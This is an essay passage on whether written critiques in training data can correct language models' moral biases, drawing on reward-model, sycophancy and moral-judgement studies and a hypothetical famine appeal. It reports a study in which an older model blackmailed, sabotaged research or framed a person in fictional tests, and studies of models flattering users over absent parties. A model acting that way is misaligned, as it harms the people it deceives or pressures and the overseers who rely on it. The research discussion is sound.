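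The changes followed a pattern. In a separate test, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture or the "better vibes". All five leaned further towards poorer countries when writing a video script than they did on average, and further towards richer ones when the prompt gave no task. Changing the task also had far more effect than rewording the question. For one Llama model, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the temperature.

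GPT-4o wasn't one of the five models, so nobody knows whether its ranking of lives would have stayed the same on a different task. But the study makes it hard to treat any such ranking as a stable preference about whose life matters. It also suggests why corrections work in some places and not in others. Pretraining exposed these models to Reddit threads, school essays and news reports in which people care about different things, and each task may bring out the attitudes that usually go with it. Trhlik and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, but say they can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants to read.

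Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options in a survey question, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When the models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking them to explain themselves first changed some of their preferences a great deal. This is another reason to be wary of any single result from Raiyan's reasoning prompts.

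### What ratings reward

When judging victims' character, models seem to go further than people in a direction that critics have urged. People tend to think better of someone's character if she has been wronged, but this effect is smaller if she had at first agreed to sexual intimacy with a man who then assaulted her. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for both tendencies. In one story, a classmate borrows Lucia's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. The models rated Lucia 0.5 to 1.9 points more moral on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke it, compared with an increase of about 0.5 among people.

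In the assault story, people rate a woman who had first consented 0.9 points lower than one who hadn't, but Liu found no such penalty in the models. Critics have written against blaming victims for decades, so this looks like a written correction that governs a model's judgement. The evidence is very thin, though. Liu ran each prompt ten times, and only two versions of ChatGPT rated the woman in both cases. The other models refused to rate her in at least one. The two ChatGPT versions gave average ratings at the top of the scale in both cases, which could hide a difference.

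If the result holds, it is another case of overshooting. People who object to blaming victims are not asking for Lucia to be judged a better person because of a broken iPad. Liu worries that such a model might reduce people to one-dimensional innocent victims, which is roughly the problem with the airstrip stories.

Ratings are a likely source of such habits, and researchers can examine them through *reward models*, which learn from human ratings to score answers and then replace the raters during much of post-training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten openly available reward models with a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Words for love, freedom and wonder scored near the top. Slurs and words for violence scored near the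 bottom, but so did some ordinary names for groups of people, and one model scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists".

They then compared the reward models' rankings of several thousand Wikipedia topics with those of 12,515 visitors to EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two topics they rank higher. The visitors placed "Black people" at about 200th, while the reward models placed it at 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues think this may come from training against harmful answers, because the names of minorities appear often in the answers that raters reject. If so, training meant to reduce abuse lowered the models' ranking of the people whom the abuse targeted, much as filtering C4 with a list of bad words removed pages about same-sex marriage.

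The reward models also tended to prefer common words. In half of the 30 combinations of model and question, this preference remained after the researchers adjusted for common words being more positive. They suspect that it came from pretraining. The preference is a problem for anyone who expects ratings to undo the effects of unequal coverage, because whatever the archive mentions most may have an advantage in the scoring.

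Some of the other gaps between people and reward models may have a different cause. The website's visitors ranked "Universe" first and "Breathing" about 17th, while the reward models ranked both around 320th and preferred "Unconditional love", "Imagination" and "Hope". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may reflect blind spots in learning about value from language alone, without the experience of having a body. The idea has some appeal because people seldom write about how good it is to breathe.

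The study didn't test the disembodiment explanation, and its list contains counterexamples. The reward models also undervalued "Computer" and "Electronics", which training text covers extensively and which people can appreciate without a body. "Sex" ranked about 70th among the visitors but about 2,020th in the reward models, and raters' caution about sexual content explains that drop more simply than disembodiment does. The visitors were whoever happened to find the website, and they saw pictures as well as words. The most suggestive example is a single word, "Breathing".

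## What a written record cannot do that a person can

Claim (d) is that written corrections serve the same purpose as lived correction. To test it on its own, suppose that people wrote down every correction, developers kept them all, and the model acts on them without prompting. The woman in Leeds still has something the model lacks, a colleague who can answer her questions, object to what she does, and phone his mother about a famine that began this morning.

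### Questioning a text

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian king who refuses to praise the invention of writing. The king predicts that people will read a great deal without a teacher and will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that written words look intelligent, as painted figures look alive, but if you question them, they "always say only one and the same thing". They reach people who have no interest in them as easily as people who understand them, and they need their author to defend them.

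The sister's essay has all these faults. A reader who wonders whether the women at the kitchen are typical of the region can't ask her, and the essay may never reach the charity worker who most needs it.

Socrates complained that writing cannot answer questions, yet his ideas survive because Plato wrote them down, a paradox that *Hostages* (2026) points out. The complaint also applies only partly to Plato's dialogue, which records objections and replies. Phaedrus objects that Socrates makes up stories about Egypt whenever he likes, and Socrates replies that what matters is whether they are true. A large archive contains many such exchanges, including Thompson's attack on Douglass's book and Douglass's answer.

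A model can draw on such exchanges for a particular reader. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) says that every current language model encodes the world's philosophical literature, and argues that models can use it well in conversation. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) cites the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn's 1783 complaint that people taught one another only through writings, and suggests that language models could contribute to the "living script" he wanted instead. A charity worker who doubts the sister's essay can raise the doubt with a model and get a reply that is not in the essay.

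The reply may depend on what the charity worker wants to hear. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, all of them cases where the forum had sided with the poster. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view, and 11 models judged both versions. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of the pairs.

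A rewritten story may make its narrator look better, so some of these verdicts clearing both parties could be reasonable. Most of the models are also several generations old. In a five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 sided with both parties less often. Where the fault remains, it is the opposite of the one Plato described, but hardly an improvement, because a model that agrees with both parties corrects neither.

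Developers may be able to train that fault away. The colleague's ability to find out things nobody has written down is harder to replace. If the woman asks whether the neighbours are typical, he can ring his mother, while a model with only the archive can only infer what is likely from accounts of other kitchens in other famines. He also spoke up before she had asked him anything. A model could volunteer an objection, but only to someone already using it.

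### A foot and a demand

When the colleague got annoyed, he gave her information but also objected to how she saw his mother's neighbours, and she had to answer him. The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks demands of this kind are central to morality.

Darwall's *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007) describes a man standing on a woman's foot. She could get him to see that she is in pain, so that he wants the pain to stop. His reason for moving would then apply to anyone able to relieve her, and she might convey it with only a grimace, without addressing him. Or she could demand that he move. If he accepts the demand as valid, he also accepts that she has the authority to make it and may complain if he ignores it. Darwall calls the reason her demand gives him a *second-personal reason*, because it exists only where one person is answerable to another. *The Second-Person Standpoint*,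 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates the idea with a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. The private's reason to do them is the sergeant's authority, regardless of any good the push-ups do.

Darwall then imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet. He may treat the rule against it as the weightiest reason there is, but he denies that anyone can demand that he follow it. According to Darwall, this man respects a rule without respecting people as persons, and he can't consistently believe he is morally obliged to follow it. A model trained on written corrections resembles him, because it may have learned never to portray famine victims as helpless even though no famine victim has ever demanded anything of it.

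A correction can be written and still make a demand of its readers. Darwall treats laws as demands addressed to everyone subject to them, and most laws are texts. He also allows people to make demands on behalf of the moral community, so the sister could publish an open letter telling charities to stop using such portrayals. The letter would be addressed to any charity director who read it, but not to a model that learned to predict it in pretraining, just as another person's mail isn't addressed to whoever finds it.

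Most newspaper readers have never faced a demand from a famine victim either. Someone whose foot is being stepped on mainly wants the man standing on it to move. A system that reliably sends money to the hungriest district and describes the people there accurately serves them better than a donor who fully acknowledges their claims and then forgets about them.

That answer works as long as the rule is right. Suppose a model has learned from critics never to use pictures of hungry children, but the women at the kitchen want one in the appeal because they think it will raise more money. Someone answerable to them would have to reconsider when they complained, but the foot-avoider would see no need to listen. So being answerable to people is also a way to discover one's mistakes, and claim (d) requires the model to have some substitute for it.

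A model could habitually change course when the people affected object, whether or not it recognizes their authority. The charity that uses the model would remain answerable to them in Darwall's full sense. The rest of his objection concerns what the model's good conduct would mean, which is a serious question in moral philosophy but matters less to someone waiting for food.

### A famine with no critics yet

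Even a complete archive covers only the mistakes people have already made. Suppose a crop disease ruins the harvest on an island. Reporters stay in the port, where 30,000 of the 100,000 residents don't have enough to eat, and their footage shows men breaking into a warehouse. Nobody has reported from the highlands, where 200,000 people live. Within a week, a charity asks a model to write an appeal and divide $1 million between the two areas according to how many people are hungry in each.

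Old critiques help with the appeal. Wainaina and others have mocked writers who let one scene represent a whole country, and a model that has learned from them would mention the families the men were trying to feed, if it knew about them, or at least not call the islanders looters. Old critiques also help with the money, because someone who knows the research on disaster coverage would not assume, as a naive reader does, that a lack of reports means a lack of hunger. They might start by assuming that the highlands are as hungry as the port.

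| Assumption about the highlands | Hungry people there | Highlands' share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| No reports, so no hunger | 0 | 0% |
| Same rate as in the port (30%) | 60,000 | 67% |
| Much lower rate (5%) | 10,000 | 25% |
| Much higher rate (60%) | 120,000 | 80% |

Applying the general lesson raises the highlands' share from nothing to $667,000, which is probably a large improvement. But the right figure could easily be $250,000 or $800,000, and nobody can learn which from an essay about an earlier famine. If the highlanders have full storehouses, following the lesson would send them money that the port needs. Somebody has to visit or phone the highlands to find out, and the most useful thing the model could do is tell the charity that.

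This assumes that a model will apply an old lesson to a case no critic has discussed. Several experiments suggest that it can, at least with special training. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models to write a draft, criticize it against a list of written principles, decide whether to revise it, and give a final answer. The lists came from a pool of 125 principles, such as being friendly, and changed from prompt to prompt, so the models could not succeed by memorizing one list.

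The researchers then tested the models on principles absent from their training. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, an AI judge preferred their answers to those of ordinary models given the same principles in their instructions. The trained models also beat models told to criticize and revise their drafts, in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons, and they kept their advantage on professional ethics in medicine and finance.

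A model like this could probably apply the principle "treat places without reports as unknown" to the island, but somebody would have to put that principle on the list. Also, a win rate measures only which of two answers is better, so both could be poor. *MoralReason* (2025) reports a similar result with whole moral theories. Models trained to reason as utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, or as deontologists, who judge them by duties, also did so in scenarios that were not in their training data.

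Training on reasons seems to transfer better than training on examples of good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an older Anthropic model that sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in fictional tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples were more likely to include the AI's ethical reasoning, misconduct fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well, although the AI faced no temptation in them.

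This fits Hills's distinction between understanding and deference. The comparison doesn't isolate that distinction, because the better examples may have differed in other ways too. When the researchers omitted a final step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct was 19%. Blackmail is also very different from neglecting the highlands. But the result does suggest that Douglass's explanation of why slaves sang would teach a model more than many appeals that are merely respectful.

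Other evidence suggests that models don't reliably apply lessons about one group to another. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compared stereotyping on different subjects with the number of published tests for each. Every model stereotyped more on the little-studied subjects, which include caste, than on the well-studied ones. If criticism of racism had taught models a general lesson about judging people by birth, that lesson should have reduced stereotyping about caste too. A lack of criticism of caste is an unlikely explanation, because Indian writers have criticized it for generations. Developers may have trained their models against the biases that had tests, though the number of tests is only a rough guide to which biases they targeted.

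Remedies also work better for some groups than for others. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), asking a small model to reconsider its answers reduced the carry-over of its existing biases about nationality and physical appearance, left it unchanged for age and religion, and increased it for sexual orientation. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), models' accuracy at recognizing toxic language ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on which group the language was about. But *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) found that training aimed at such gaps also helped groups it had left out.

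None of these studies involved a new disaster. Together they make it likely that a model can apply an old critique to the island if a developer has trained it to reason from principles or a user supplies the right principle. It would be unwise to assume that a model will do so without either.

### What writing does better

The colleague is not an ideal corrector either. His mother lives in one region, and he naturally cares more about that region than about others. A week of arguing with someone like him could easily move a reader's favouritism from one district to another. A written record can set many cases side by side. Eisensee and Strömberg used records of thousands of disasters to see that the Olympics made American relief less likely, which nobody who lived through a flood in 1988 could have told from the experience.

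Writing also lets readers learn from people they will never meet. The villagers who spoke to Casement are long dead, and most British readers could not have visited them when they were alive. Some witnesses can speak frankly only from a distance. The man who told Colonel Lloyd the truth to his face lost his home for it, but Douglass, writing from Massachusetts, could describe the same plantation to thousands of strangers.

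A text also stays the same when a community's mood changes. Smith's citizen at war sought his neighbours' approval, but their anger can't change a book written before the war. Plato thought it a defect that writing always repeats the same words, but here it is a strength.

Irrelevant details can still influence whoever reads them, and models are easy to influence. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Zhang, 2026) describes 60 emotional images and stories with no bearing on the moral question. Adding them to standard tests shifted models' moral judgements by over 30%, even in cases with a clear answer. So a model that learned a fair view of the islanders from a century of steady prose might still judge them harshly because the charity pasted in a description of the warehouse.

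### Feedback from whoever is present

A model keeps learning after pretraining. Raters compare its answers, users approve or complain, and many models can search for documents written the same day. Each of these does part of what the colleague did.

Recent documents help most with new crises. If a journalist reaches the highlands on the eighth day, a model that searches the web can change how it divides the money that afternoon. Until then, it is missing the same information as every newspaper reader, and a search for the highlands will return stories about the port.

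Ratings supply the disapproval that Smith thought so important, but they come from particular people. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, compares two ways of teaching a machine what people want. In the first, the machine watches a person, infers her goal, and adopts it as its own. In the second, which developers used for ChatGPT, the machine learns from paid raters' choices. Christian likens the second to seeking the approval of a focus group, and says a central question is therefore whose values the system embodies.

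A focus group can protect people outside the group. As Christian notes, models trained on such a group's ratings usually refuse to help a user extort money from a coworker, even though the coworker never rated anything. The raters can protect the coworker because everyone knows that extortion has a victim. They are less able to correct mediated moral bias, since raters who have never heard of the highlands will see nothing wrong with an appeal that omits the highlands.

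Users are an even less reliable source of correction on behalf of absent people. Many of the researchers behind the Reddit study also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Participants received replies that either endorsed or criticized their side of a quarrel. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model. Those whose side the model endorsed became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

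The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Yet participants rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to return to the model that wrote them. In the Reddit study, Cheng and colleagues found that collections of ratings used in post-training also reward such flattery. A developer who trains on this kind of feedback will tend to make the model favor the user over the people they write about.

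This is very different from being corrected by someone in daily life. If an app had asked the woman in Leeds to rate her first argument with her colleague, she might well have given it one star. But she couldn't easily avoid him, whereas a user who dislikes a model's criticism can close the window or try another model.

Developers can reduce their dependence on users' approval by training models on written principles and the reasons for them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained on identical final examples could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents about what their values should be. Documents and feedback may therefore work best together, with the documents explaining why absent people matter and the feedback showing where the model's answers still leave them out.

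The closest substitute for the colleague would be feedback from the people an answer affects. A charity could show its draft appeal to the women at the kitchen before sending it out, and pass their objections on to the developer. But the women would be judging the work of an organization that feeds their neighbours, and like many of the slaves Douglass knew, they might decide it was safer to say they were content.
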